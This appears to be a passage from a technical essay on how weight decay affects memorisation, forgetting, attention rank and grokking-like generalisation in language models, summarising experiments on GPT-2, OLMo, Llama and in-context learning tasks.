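Pretraining and grokking experiments differ less in their amount of weight decay than one might expect. In a GPT-2 run by D'Angelo and colleagues with λ = 0.1, the learning rate fell from 0.0006 to 0.00006 over 50,000 steps. Over that run, decay would have shrunk a weight with no gradient to maintain it to about a fifth of its original size. In the March 2026 sweep by Truong and colleagues, networks with λ = 1 generalised 990 steps after memorising, by which time decay would have shrunk such a weight to 37% of its original size. GPT-2 underwent more decay than some networks need to grok, but it lacked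 the period of small gradients in which decay determines the outcome.

### Solutions between memorising and the rule

Varma and colleagues say their explanation relies on "there being no circuits in between the two clusters", one that memorises and one that generalises. They attribute the sharp change in test performance to this gap.

Text probably leaves no such gap. A model could complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" using a stored copy of the sentence, an association between the tower and Paris that works in many sentences, or a general routine for looking up locations. Weight decay might gradually shift a model towards the more general methods, without a long delay or a jump in performance. There would also be no single critical dataset size, since one fact may appear in thousands of documents and another in two.

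### Weight decay before a normalisation layer

Most language models contain normalisation layers such as LayerNorm. Weights that feed directly into such a layer are scale-invariant, meaning that shrinking them all by the same factor leaves the output unchanged.

Weight decay still affects them, because an update of a given size changes small weights proportionally more than large ones. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023) worked out the consequences for several optimisers, including AdamW, in *Rotational Equilibrium*.

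Let w be a list of C scale-invariant weights and L the loss, so that L(rw) = L(w) for every positive r. Differentiating both sides with respect to r, at r = 1, gives

w · ∇L(w) = 0.

The gradient is therefore at right angles to the weights, w. AdamW moves each of the C weights by roughly η, whatever the size of its gradient, so the step's length is about η√C. Adam's rescaling can tilt the step away from a right angle, but Kosson and colleagues assume that random differences between batches dominate the gradient, which keeps the step at right angles to w on average. By Pythagoras's theorem, the step then adds η²C to the squared norm.

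Weight decay multiplies w by 1 − ηλ, which takes about 2ηλ‖w‖² off the squared norm. Growth and decay balance when

2ηλ‖w‖² = η²C, so ‖w‖ = √(ηC / 2λ).

The size of each step relative to the weights is then

η√C / ‖w‖ = √(2ηλ).

With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, a typical weight settles at about 0.07 and each step is 1.4% of the norm. Raising λ to 0.4 halves the weights and doubles the relative step to 2.8%. Adam averages its gradients over several steps, which at the usual setting makes individual steps about 0.23 times as long but doesn't change where the weights settle. The squared norm approaches its settled value over roughly 1/(2ηλ) steps, or 5,000 for λ = 0.1.

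Kosson and colleagues derived these formulas for weights that change at random, and found that they predict the behaviour of real networks well. The balance depends on the learning rate, the strength of weight decay and the number of weights, but not on what the network has learned. A memorising circuit made of such weights can shrink as easily as a general one, because shrinking doesn't lower the logits of either. The toy argument's link between norm and logits therefore doesn't hold for these weights.

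A whole transformer is not scale-invariant, though. Each block receives a normalised copy of the model's activations and adds its output to the originals, so doubling a block's output weights increases its contribution relative to the rest. The model's output matrix comes after the last normalisation layer and directly sets the size of the logits. In Truong and colleagues' clamp experiment, enlarging this matrix still delayed grokking in a transformer with LayerNorm. Some pressure towards efficient circuits could therefore remain in a language model, but only on some of the weights.

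### The effective learning rate in language models

If weight decay mainly changes the relative size of updates, changing the learning rate should have the same effect. D'Angelo and colleagues tested this with GPT-2 Small. With weight decay of λ = 0.1 or 0.3, the loss was higher early in training than without weight decay, but lower at the end. They then trained a model without weight decay, setting the learning rate at each step so that the ratio of learning rate to weight norm matched that of a run with weight decay. The loss matched that run's loss throughout training.

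Weight decay lowers the loss late in training because it keeps updates larger relative to the weights. Without it, the weight norm keeps growing, so the effective learning rate falls faster than the developer scheduled. The higher effective learning rate under weight decay speeds up learning but also makes the weights jump around more from batch to batch. At first, this extra noise hides the faster learning. When the schedule lowers the learning rate towards the end, the noise fades and the loss drops below that of the run without weight decay.

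The match held only in 32-bit arithmetic. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format that is standard for training language models, the runs without weight decay diverged partway through. In a separate test with longer passages and a learning rate of 0.001, all three runs without weight decay failed in bfloat16, while weight decay kept training stable. So developers have a reason to use weight decay that is unrelated to memorisation.

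Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, measured the effect more precisely. In 26 comparisons on models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters, they gave runs very different learning rates and norms but the same ratio between the two. The median difference in loss was 0.0025, whereas changing only the random seed in their most thoroughly tested model made a difference of 0.011 to 0.016. A run without weight decay and with an adjusted learning rate matched the loss of a run with λ = 0.1 to within 0.005 on average.

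They also improved on weight decay by making the norm larger. They roughly matched the norm of a model trained with λ = 0.3, but let it grow faster late in training, which lowered the effective learning rate more quickly. This run finished with a lower loss than the run with ordinary weight decay, so smaller weights cannot explain the gain.

Scale invariance does not fully explain these results. Normalisation layers usually include adjustable multipliers called gains. When Liu and colleagues fixed the gains, the model became more scale-invariant, but the average mismatch between runs rose from 0.005 to 0.018. They don't know why. They also limit their claim to the loss, since two models with the same loss can differ in their internal representations. Weight decay could still influence which circuits a model forms, but its usual benefit in single-pass pretraining is not evidence of this.

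### One pass against 96

Ni and colleagues compared the two kinds of training directly in October 2025. They trained models with one billion parameters, with and without weight decay, on either 96 billion different tokens or the same one billion tokens repeated 96 times.

Most of the paper is about diffusion language models, which learn to fill in randomly hidden tokens, but it includes the same tests on ordinary models that predict the next token. Ordinary models trained on 96 billion different tokens gained nothing from weight decay and learned faster without it. When the tokens were repeated, removing weight decay made both the loss on held-out text and the benchmark scores much worse. Both settings processed the same number of tokens, so the difference comes from repetition.

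The single-pass result seems to conflict with the small gain D'Angelo and colleagues found, but both could hold if weight decay works through the effective learning rate. Its benefit should then depend on whether the learning rate was already well chosen, and could easily be slightly positive in one set-up and slightly negative in another.

Training without weight decay hardly hurt the diffusion models, even after 96 passes over the data, although they still did somewhat better with it. Diffusion training hides different tokens on each pass, so the examples never repeat exactly. In *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found that randomly hiding input tokens also protected ordinary models from overfitting.

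Gao and colleagues trained ordinary models with 0.6 billion parameters for 120 passes over 3 billion tokens. With weight decay at the common default of λ = 0.1, held-out loss began to rise after about 28 passes. Raising λ to 0.5 increased the average score on six benchmarks from 46.8% to 50.0%. Dropout, which switches off random activations during training, scored 51.3%. Dropout does not directly penalise the parameter norm, so much of the benefit of weight decay on repeated text may be achievable without favouring small weights.

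### How much weight decay suits repeated text?

The usual λ of 0.1 comes from training runs that repeat little of their text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) looked for the best λ when text is scarce but computing power is not. They limited training to 200 million tokens of web text and, for each of four model sizes, jointly tuned λ, the learning rate and the number of passes over the text. The last column of the table, calculated from their settings, gives the share of each weight that weight decay removes per step at the peak learning rate.

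| Parameters | Tokens per parameter | Best λ | Best number of passes | Removed per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 1.3 | 0.8 | 16 | 0.24% |
| 300 million | 0.67 | 1.6 | 16 | 0.48% |
| 600 million | 0.33 | 3.2 | 8 | 0.32% |
| 1.4 billion | 0.14 | 3.2 | 8 | 0.32% |

The best λ was 8 to 32 times the usual value. The decay per step was stronger than the 0.1% that Nanda and colleagues used for addition. With the usual λ, the 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than the 600-million one because it overfitted. Once λ was tuned, every increase in size lowered the held-out loss. The standard recipe would have needed about 2.1 times as much text to match the largest tuned model.

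Repetition doesn't always require stronger weight decay. Kim and colleagues also trained groups of models and averaged their logits. The best large groups used roughly half as much weight decay and twice as many passes, so each member overfitted more. The researchers suggest that such members may learn different features of the text, which averaging then combines. When they continued training a finished 3-billion-parameter model on mathematical text, repeating the text helped but weight decay did not.

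Kotha and Liang (2026) found another exception in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*. They trained a 150-million-parameter model on 4 billion tokens, ending with a 4-million-token set, such as mathematics or code, that appeared 32 times. Changing λ had a small and noisy effect on how well the model learned this set. Mixing ordinary web text back in helped more. Unlike a whole dataset repeated throughout training, the repeated set took up only about 32 of the 1,024 training steps, and weight decay at the default λ of 0.1 could have removed at most 1% of any weight in that time.

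### What would more reuse of text change?

Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power used for pretraining grows fourfold each year, while the supply of web text grows by 3%. Over five years at those rates, computing power would grow about a thousandfold and the supply of text by 16%. Developers who want to use that power will have to repeat their text, generate synthetic text or train models that are larger relative to their data.

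Repeating documents in pretraining would restore some of the conditions of the toy argument. Memorising a document would lower the loss when the document appears again. The training loss could also fall below the floor set by the ambiguity of language. In the earlier example, a model that recognises the document from its preceding words can recall which of the two continuations comes next. Weight decay could then act against what the model has memorised.

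But normalisation layers would remain, and so would the many partly general solutions that text allows. Language models also haven't responded to further training as models do in grokking so far. Kim and colleagues settled on 8 or 16 passes because, with the other settings at their best values, neither more nor fewer passes gave a lower held-out loss. They compared neighbouring settings, so a late improvement after thousands of passes is still possible, but nothing in these experiments looks like the start of one.

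Better results on repeated text also don't show that weight decay is replacing memorisation with smaller general circuits. D'Angelo and colleagues trained image classifiers for many passes over the data and found runs that ended with the same norm and training loss but different test errors. The runs with lower test error had used a larger learning rate earlier in training. A preference for low loss and small weights can't explain the difference in test error, because the runs matched on both.

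They propose that weight decay helps here by keeping the training loss above zero. The gradients then keep varying from batch to batch, and with a large learning rate this noise steers the network towards solutions whose outputs are less sensitive to small changes in the weights. This can't explain the cleanup that Nanda and colleagues observed, because they used the whole training set at every step, so their gradients had no batch noise. Language models do train on batches, so weight decay could help them in this way on repeated text even if their general circuits needed at least as much norm as memorising the text.

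## Does weight decay make language models memorise less or become more compact?

The loss comparisons in the last section can't show whether weight decay changes what a language model has memorised or how compactly the model stores it. Some researchers have tested this more directly, by planting text in the training data and measuring how long a model retains it, or by counting the directions a model's attention matrices use.

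### Planting test questions in the training data

Benchmark questions often leak into the web text that developers train on, so a model's test score may partly reflect memorisation. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) trained models of 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters on web text and deliberately inserted multiple-choice questions from seven benchmarks at random positions. Each inserted question appeared between 4 and 144 times, and another 10,000 questions were held out. They measured memorisation as the model's accuracy on the inserted questions minus its accuracy on the held-out ones.

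The table shows accuracy, in per cent, for models trained on the compute-optimal 20 tokens per parameter.

| Parameters | Held-out | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 80.7 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 89.2 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 93.0 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 91.9 | 95.4 |

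Four copies among billions of tokens raised the largest model's accuracy by more than 15 points. More training text reduced the effect. In the smallest model, 12 copies added 18 points after training on twice the compute-optimal amount of text but made no detectable difference after training on 15 times that amount.

To find out why, Bordt and colleagues planted all the questions in one early stretch of a run, between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and then continued on clean text. After another 2.5 billion tokens, the model still did better on every group of planted questions than on the held-out ones. After 12.5 billion, it did no better even on the questions it had seen 144 times. This advantage disappeared only when the clean text was new. When they repeated the same 100 million tokens instead, the gap in loss between the planted and held-out questions shrank for a while and then levelled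 off above zero.

Larger models forget too. Bordt and colleagues took a partly trained copy of OLMo-7B, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and showed it questions from four benchmarks four times each. Its accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on average. After they resumed normal training, the gain shrank by 87% within 25,000 steps. The remaining gain was about 2 points on two benchmarks and no longer statistically significant on the other two. A version with 1.2 billion parameters forgot at a similar rate relative to its size, since the larger model has 5.9 times as many parameters and needed 5.9 times as many tokens to forget.

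These results are about benchmark questions, and Bordt and colleagues warn that models may forget random strings or personal details at a different rate.

### How fast does an old update fade?

Every training step adds an update to the weights, and weight decay then shrinks that update at each later step. If the next n steps have learning rates η₁ to ηₙ, the fraction of the update that survives is

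(1 − η₁λ)(1 − η₂λ) … (1 − ηₙλ).

Bordt and colleagues call this product the cumulative weight decay. The final weights are the sum of the starting weights and all the updates, each multiplied by the fraction that remains after decay. Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset size*, describe the same sum as a moving average of recent updates. With a constant learning rate, the average covers roughly the last 1/(ηλ) steps.

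With η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, weight decay removes 0.003% of an old update at each step. The update fades to 37% of its size in about 33,000 steps and to 1% in about 150,000. In a typical grokking run, with η = 0.001 and λ = 1, an update fades to the same levels in 1,000 and 4,600 steps.

Once weight decay has removed an update from the weights, the model should no longer depend on the examples that produced it, so cumulative weight decay should set an upper limit on how much the model remembers. This isn't a proof, because those examples also affected the course of training and may have left traces in later updates. Bordt and colleagues tested the limit by continuing to train the contaminated 124-million-parameter model with four strengths of weight decay. Stronger decay made the model forget faster. At every strength, its advantage on questions planted 144 times fell faster than the cumulative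 weight decay.

The limit is loose because new updates also overwrite old ones. With η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, weight decay alone would leave an old update at 47% of its size after 25,000 steps, the time in which OLMo-7B lost 87% of its gain. When Bordt and colleagues repeated the 124-million-parameter experiment without any weight decay, the model still forgot a great deal, but somewhat more slowly. After 12.5 billion tokens of clean text, it kept a statistically significant advantage on the questions it had seen 144 times, an advantage that had disappeared in the run with decay.

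Cumulative weight decay depends only on λ and the learning rates, so researchers can calculate it even for models that are too expensive to retrain. Bordt and colleagues estimate that Llama 3 405B has probably forgotten the first 10% of its training data, assuming that its developers used λ = 0.1. They estimate 40% for OLMo-7B. These models can still know facts from the early data if later text repeated them.

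### Erasing memories and displacing them

This kind of forgetting differs from cleanup in grokking. After Bordt and colleagues stopped planting questions, the model didn't need the memorised answers to predict the later text, so weight decay could shrink the updates that stored them without raising the loss on that text. Those updates would have faded even if the answers needed less norm than anything else in the model. This kind of forgetting therefore doesn't require a more efficient general circuit, or anything else, to replace what was memorised.

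A grokking network, by contrast, keeps training on the sums it has memorised, so the gradient restores any stored answer that weight decay shrinks. The memorised answer can disappear permanently only if another circuit takes over, and weight decay favours the replacement only if the other circuit is more efficient.

Erasure may still make a language model more general, because almost any text uses its knowledge of grammar, while few documents use its memory of one particular paragraph. But the model then keeps whatever later text continues to use, which needn't be general. It can retain a famous quotation word for word because the quotation keeps coming up, and lose a general method for a kind of problem that rarely appears in training. Timing mattered in this way for the planted questions, which the model remembered best when their copies were spread evenly through training, better even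 than when the copies were concentrated near the end.

Frequently repeated passages are a closer parallel to grokking, because the model keeps training on them. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied such passages in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, using Pythia, a family of open models with saved copies from many stages of training. They counted a passage as memorised if the finished model, given its first 32 tokens, reproduced the next 32 exactly. For each saved copy, they simulated a training step and split the change in the passage's loss into parts due to the passage itself, the other text and weight decay.

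For memorised passages with more than five copies in the training data, both the other text and weight decay tended to raise the loss, mainly through the lower layers. The extra copies were apparently needed to offset this increase. For memorised passages with five copies or fewer, weight decay had almost no effect in the second half of training. Its effect on the passages with more copies also weakened as models grew, and in the largest models weight decay slightly favoured memorised text on average.

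As in grokking, weight decay can therefore work against text that a language model is still learning. But the finished models could still reproduce these passages, so nothing had displaced the memorised text. The evidence is also approximate, because Eichin and colleagues analysed 32 passages of each kind per model and their simulated training steps left out Adam's running average of past gradients.

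### Does a model retain less of its training text overall?

In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, changing only λ between runs of the same model. After training OLMo-2 models with 1.5 billion parameters for a single pass over 30 billion tokens, they compared each model's loss on the training text with its loss on held-out text. The gap shrank steadily as λ rose from 0 to 1.

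D'Angelo and colleagues found almost no gap in single-pass training, but the training loss there comes from text the model hasn't yet learned from. Han and colleagues tested the finished model on its training text, so their gap measures how much the model has retained.

Cumulative weight decay may explain the smaller gap. One can use the learning rates that Han and colleagues list to calculate how much of an update remains at the end of the run.

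| When the model made the update | Surviving at λ = 0.1 | Surviving at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| When the learning rate peaked, 10% of the way through | 75% | 6% |
| Halfway through | 92% | 43% |

A model trained with λ = 1 has lost most of its early updates, along with anything specific to the documents that produced them. This forgetting could close the gap even if memorising and generalising circuits do not compete.

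### The rank of attention matrices

Attention layers let a model use information from earlier tokens when it processes the current one. The product of the query and key matrices determines how much weight the model gives each earlier token, and the product of the value and projection matrices determines what information it takes from that token. The rank of each product is one measure of how compact it is.

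*Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) shows why weight decay should lower these ranks. Suppose the two matrices have strengths a and b along some direction, so their product has strength s = ab. The smallest weights that give this product are a = b = √s, which makes the penalty (λ/2)(a² + b²) equal to λs. This penalty pushes s towards zero equally hard at any strength, so it can remove a weak direction completely. The penalty on a single matrix would be (λ/2)s², which has almost no effect on a direction that is already weak.

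Weight decay with coefficient λ weakens each direction in a simple linear network. If the network is a product of two matrices, a direction that would have strength s without weight decay has strength s − λ instead, or zero if λ is larger than s. If the network is a single matrix, the strength falls to s/(1 + λ).

| Strength without decay | Product of two matrices, λ = 0.4 | Single matrix, λ = 0.4 |
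|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.43 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.14 |

Kobayashi and colleagues also prove that, under gradient flow with bounded weights, the penalty on the two matrices approaches this penalty on their product exponentially fast. Weight decay can therefore start to push the product towards low rank long before the training loss settles, so the effect can occur in pretraining too.

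Han and colleagues measured rank as the share of singular values needed to make up 95% of their total. In their OLMo-2 models, λ = 1 roughly halved the rank of the query-key product, but the default of λ = 0.1 left it almost full. The value-projection product stayed close to full rank even at λ = 1. In the Llama-2 models, the rank of this product collapsed at higher λ, and performance dropped sharply at the same point. Kobayashi and colleagues had found a noticeable reduction in rank at λ = 0.1 in a 125-million-parameter model, so the effect of the default λ depends on the set-up.

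Lower rank doesn't seem to be the main way weight decay helps. Kobayashi and colleagues varied λ separately for the attention layers and for the feed-forward layers, which process each token on its own, and measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss. With λ = 0.1 in attention, raising λ from 0 to 0.25 in the feed-forward layers lowered perplexity from 11.92 to 11.52. With λ = 0.25 in the feed-forward layers, raising the attention λ from 0 to 0.1 lowered perplexity only from 11.63 to 11.52, and raising it further to 0.25 increased perplexity to 11.58.

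Low rank doesn't show that a model has learned a general rule either. Weight decay removes directions that do little to reduce the loss, whether they encode part of a rule or part of a memorised passage. Han and colleagues conjecture that a lower rank keeps the model from fitting noise in its training text, but they didn't test this by changing the rank on its own.

### Why is the best λ sometimes above 0.1?

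In several of Han and colleagues' single-pass runs, pretraining loss was lowest at a λ well above 0.1. This seems to conflict with Ni and colleagues' finding that weight decay gave no benefit in a single pass. Part of the explanation is that the effect of a given λ depends heavily on the learning rate and the number of steps.

*Power Lines* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) compares runs by their timescale, which is 1/(ηλ) divided by the total number of steps, using the peak value of η. A timescale of 0.2 means the final weights mostly reflect updates from about the last fifth of the run. A timescale well above 1 means training ends before weight decay has had much effect. The table gives timescales calculated from the settings Han and colleagues report.

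| Model | Tokens per parameter | Timescale at λ = 0.1 | Best λ for pretraining loss | Timescale at that λ | Best λ for fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion | 20 | 4.2 | 0.5 | 0.84 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 2.6 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.17 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1.5 billion | 20 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 0.29 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1.5 billion | 140 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.3 |

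λ = 0.1 was too weak to have much effect in the four shorter runs but strong enough in the longest, where higher values made the pretraining loss worse. Bergsma and colleagues found the same trend across hundreds of models. The best timescale was about 1 at one token per parameter and fell to 0.01 at 1,000, roughly as the inverse square root. That gives about 0.2 at 20 tokens per parameter and 0.08 at 140. Han and colleagues' runs match this only loosely, but they tried few values of λ for some models and used different learning-rate schedules.

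The timescale doesn't fully account for the null result. Ni and colleagues trained for so many steps that, at λ = 0.1 and their usual settings, the timescale would have been about 0.27. Weight decay had time to act but still didn't help. However, they only compared training with and without it, and the gain from a well-chosen λ in a single pass is small. When Bergsma and colleagues tuned λ for a 610-million-parameter model, its loss fell by at most 0.005 at near-optimal batch sizes. A slightly different learning rate could easily hide such a gain.

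Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, found that the strength of weight decay, λ, barely affected performance in a single pass over the data but mattered more when the data was repeated. They trained models with 12.6 billion parameters on 252 billion tokens and scored them on 22 tasks. In a single pass, the score was 0.550 with their default λ of 0.0316, 0.547 with twice that and 0.546 with three times. When they repeated a smaller dataset ten times, doubling λ raised the score from 0.489 to 0.523, a change about ten times as large as in the single pass.

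### Better after fine-tuning

Han and colleagues found that more weight decay in pretraining can help a model learn later tasks even when it raises pretraining loss. They fine-tuned their models, which means training them further, on twelve narrower tasks, including six sets of reasoning problems. Models pretrained with more weight decay generally learned these tasks better, up to a point. In the longest run, pretraining loss rose from 2.609 at λ = 0.1 to 2.621 at λ = 0.3 and 2.706 at λ = 1, yet both models with stronger decay did noticeably better on reasoning after fine-tuning.

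The effective learning rate during fine-tuning is unlikely to be the whole explanation for why models with stronger decay do better. By the formula of Kosson and colleagues, a tenfold increase in λ makes scale-invariant weights about 3.2 times smaller. If that were the whole explanation, a learning rate about 3.2 times higher should let the models with weaker decay catch up. Han and colleagues varied the fine-tuning learning rate sixfold on two of the datasets, and the models with stronger decay stayed ahead even when each model had its best settings.

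Han and colleagues suggest three other explanations for the effect of weight decay on fine-tuning: lower attention rank, less overfitting to the training text and better-organised representations. To test the last, they trained linear classifiers to predict the sentiment or topic of a text from a model's internal activations. The classifiers were generally more accurate for models with stronger weight decay. Han and colleagues say that the effect of λ on fine-tuning is causal, because they changed nothing else, but that the evidence for all three explanations is only correlational.

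None of these experiments shows a general algorithm replacing a memorised one. Nanda and colleagues could measure how much each circuit contributed at every stage for modular addition because they knew the algorithm. The language-model experiments included no comparable measurement. A model can forget a passage, lose attention rank and represent topics more clearly without switching from one method of producing an answer to another.

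Arefin, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) found in *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining* that weight decay can also improve pretraining simply by changing the size of later steps. They used Muon, an optimiser whose updates to each weight matrix have a roughly fixed size. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, they applied weight decay for the first 44% of training and then turned it off. At that point the loss was 0.26 higher than in a run without decay. It fell below that run's loss 73% of the way through training and finished 0.028 lower.

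Arefin and colleagues reproduced a similar late improvement without shrinking the weights, which is a reason to doubt that this one is grokking. In a smaller model, early decay had lowered the final loss by 0.017. They recorded the relative step sizes from the runs with and without decay and imposed them on new runs in which every weight matrix kept its starting norm. The step sizes from the run with decay lowered the final loss by about 0.022, and most of this gain came from steps after the decay had ended.

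The timing also differs from grokking, where weight decay has its main effect after the network has fitted its training data. In the Muon experiments, a short period of decay at the start of training lowered the final loss, while an equally long period starting 60% of the way through raised it at all three model sizes tested. The late period left less time for recovery, so this doesn't rule out a slower cleanup, but the benefit of early decay didn't depend on one.

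## Do general circuits replace memorising ones in larger models and on language-like tasks?

When a general circuit replaces a memorising one, a model still gives the right answers to its training examples but produces them in a different way, so training loss alone can't reveal the change. Researchers need test questions on which memory and the general method give different answers, and these are easiest to write for a task they designed themselves. In one well-studied task of this kind, training instead moved the network towards memory.

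### From copying to stored answers

In-context learning is a model's ability to learn something new from its input without any change to its weights. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, gave transformers a task that they could solve either in context or from memory. The model saw eight images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and had to label a ninth. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so the model could copy their label. Each character also kept the same label throughout training, so the model could instead memorise the labels of all 1,600 characters.

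To test for copying, Singh and colleagues gave the characters in each sequence random new labels, so memorised labels were no help. To test for memory, they left the ninth character out of the first eight, so the model could not copy its label. Copying is the more general method because it also works with new labels. A 12-layer transformer learned to copy first. Over tens of millions of further steps, it lost the ability to copy, while its accuracy on the memory test slowly rose and its training loss kept falling. Singh and colleagues call this, in a sense, the opposite of grokking.

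They then added a squared penalty on the weights. At moderate strengths, copying lasted throughout training, and what little memory had formed faded. When the penalty was too strong, copying faded again, even though memory never developed. They inferred from the penalty's effect that copying needs a smaller norm than stored labels, but they did not compare the two circuits' norms.

Varma and colleagues suggest that circuit efficiency explains the result, because copying is a general algorithm that weight decay should favour when there are enough labels to memorise. Copying did last longer when Singh and colleagues used more characters, but those runs had no weight penalty, so weight decay can't have caused the difference. Each character also appears less often when there are more of them, which slows memorisation.

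Lyu and Li's theorem suggests that gradient descent should drift towards the more efficient circuit even without weight decay, yet the networks trained without a penalty drifted towards memorising. The theorem doesn't strictly cover Adam or transformers, so this is not a contradiction. Which circuit is more efficient may also depend on the size of the logits. Singh and colleagues suggest that attention never matches two images perfectly, which could limit how confident a copying network becomes. Copying might then need less norm than memorising at moderate logits, but more at the very large logits that a network reaches without a penalty. Comparing the two norms at several logit sizes would test this.

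### Which weights does the penalty shrink?

The effect of weight decay also depends on which parts of the model it penalises. When Singh and colleagues applied it only to the attention layers, copying still faded, but it lasted longer when they applied it to the feed-forward layers or the image encoder. Earlier research had linked feed-forward layers to stored facts, so weight decay there probably discourages memorising.

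Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, found the reverse effect in a one-layer transformer on a similar task, which used random vectors instead of images and only two possible labels. Copying faded when they penalised the attention weights more heavily than the feed-forward weights.

They explain this with a simplified model in which attention and memory each add to the logit of the right answer. Attention contributes about w once copying has formed. The loss is then roughly

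c·e^(−w) + (λ/2)w²,

where λ penalises only the copying strength, w. The number c is about 1 when nothing is memorised and falls as memory improves. The loss is lowest when w·e^w = c/λ. The table gives the solution for λ = 0.001.

| c | Best copying strength, w |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.25 |
| 0.01 | 1.75 |
| 0.001 | 0.57 |
| 0.0001 | 0.09 |

Once the network can copy, it memorises slowly because little loss remains to drive memorisation. As memorisation continues, copying reduces the loss by less, until the reduction no longer offsets copying's weight penalty. Weight decay therefore removes the general circuit in this model. Without weight decay, w keeps growing and copying persists.

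In Singh and colleagues' larger transformers, however, copying faded without any weight penalty, so the simplified model can't fully explain the fading there. Together, the two studies show that weight decay can help or hinder the general circuit, depending on which circuit's weights it shrinks.

Nguyen and Reddy also offer a different explanation for why a network needs a minimum amount of data to generalise. Their transformer memorised when the training set had well under 10,000 items and learned to copy when it had many more. The feed-forward layers could have memorised the larger sets too, but this took longer, and the network learned to copy first. From the measured speed of memorisation, they predicted that the threshold would grow as the number of examples in the context to the power 1.43, and they measured a power of 1.41. The threshold appeared with a weight decay of only 10⁻¹⁰,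 so a sharp threshold in dataset size is not by itself evidence that two circuits need different norms.

In *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024) also attribute the rise and fall of in-context learning to the distribution of the training data. They produced similar behaviour in a full language model by fine-tuning it on different collections of prompts.

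### Two methods that share a layer

The method that replaced copying used stored associations to choose between the labels in the context. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with a two-layer transformer, 12,800 characters and only two labelled images in each context. When the right label was missing from the context, the finished network gave it 0.08% of the time. When the right label was present but attached to the wrong image, the network ranked it above the other label 98.7% of the time.

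Copying and this hybrid method used the same second layer. When the researchers put the final second layer into checkpoints from earlier in training, the networks behaved almost as before, except those from the very beginning. The switch between the two methods took place in the first layer, where attention moved from the previous item to the current one.

The shared layer even helped the copying method form. On data where only copying worked, a new network made little progress for a long time, but it learned quickly when the researchers gave it the second layer of a network that had ended up using the hybrid method. The two-circuit model of Varma and colleagues can't describe this well, because it gives each circuit its own weights and norm.

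Changing the data was enough to stop the switch. Normally the context contained a different drawing of the character that the network had to label. When it contained the same drawing, copying persisted in both the two-layer network and a 12-layer one. This supports the earlier suggestion that imperfect matching puts copying at a disadvantage. The experiment also shows that weight decay is not the only way to preserve the general method, but it doesn't rule out a role for efficiency, because the researchers did not vary weight decay or compare norms.

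### Combining facts

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers Are Implicit Reasoners*, trained transformers from scratch on invented facts and conclusions that follow from them. The networks had to give each conclusion without writing out the steps. They could memorise the training conclusions, but had to combine facts to reach new ones. As in grokking, they learned to answer the new ones only after training far beyond the point where they fitted the training set.

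Wang and colleagues examined the networks' internals during training and related the change to the relative efficiency of the memorising and generalising circuits. Their result is the closest parallel to modular addition on a language-like task, but the circuit that replaced memorisation did not always work for all the facts a network knew. Networks that had learned to chain two facts together could not do so with facts they had never seen in a chain during training, whereas networks that had learned to compare two quantities could also compare facts that had not appeared in comparisons during training.

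### A network that never generalised

In *Too Big to Think*, Barron and White (2025) trained small language models on single-digit addition and subtraction, written out character by character, and the larger ones failed to grok. The training data included 196 expressions and left out only four: 5 + 7, 7 + 5, 5 − 7 and 7 − 5. A model with 1,460 parameters got the held-out expressions right in all 40 attempts at its best point in training. Three larger models, with 5,260 to 10.6 million parameters, learned the training expressions but got none of the 40 right.

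Barron and White then trained the largest model for 1.5 million steps, and it still got no held-out answers right. This is a weak test of whether weight decay would eventually remove memorisation, because the learning rate was only 0.000001 and λ was 0.1. With AdamW, decay at those settings would shrink an otherwise unchanged weight by only about 14% over the run. In the March 2026 sweep by Truong and colleagues, the squared norm fell about tenfold at λ = 1. Weight decay alone would take about 11.5 million steps to produce the same fall at Barron and White's settings.

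Their shorter control runs are more informative. In these, the models with 5,260 and 19,940 parameters trained for 30,000 steps with weight decay λ = 0.1 and an initial learning rate of 0.01. These settings are enough to shrink an unused weight almost to zero, yet neither model got any held-out expression right.

Even so, the result doesn't contradict the efficiency argument. With only 196 answers to store, memorising may need smaller weights than the rule does. Because all four held-out expressions use the same two digits, the test can't distinguish a complete lookup table from a method that works for most pairs but fails on this one. The smallest model's success was also narrow. On problems that included numbers from 10 to 19, its accuracy was 0% for addition and 4.75% for subtraction.

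### Delayed improvement in a pretrained language model

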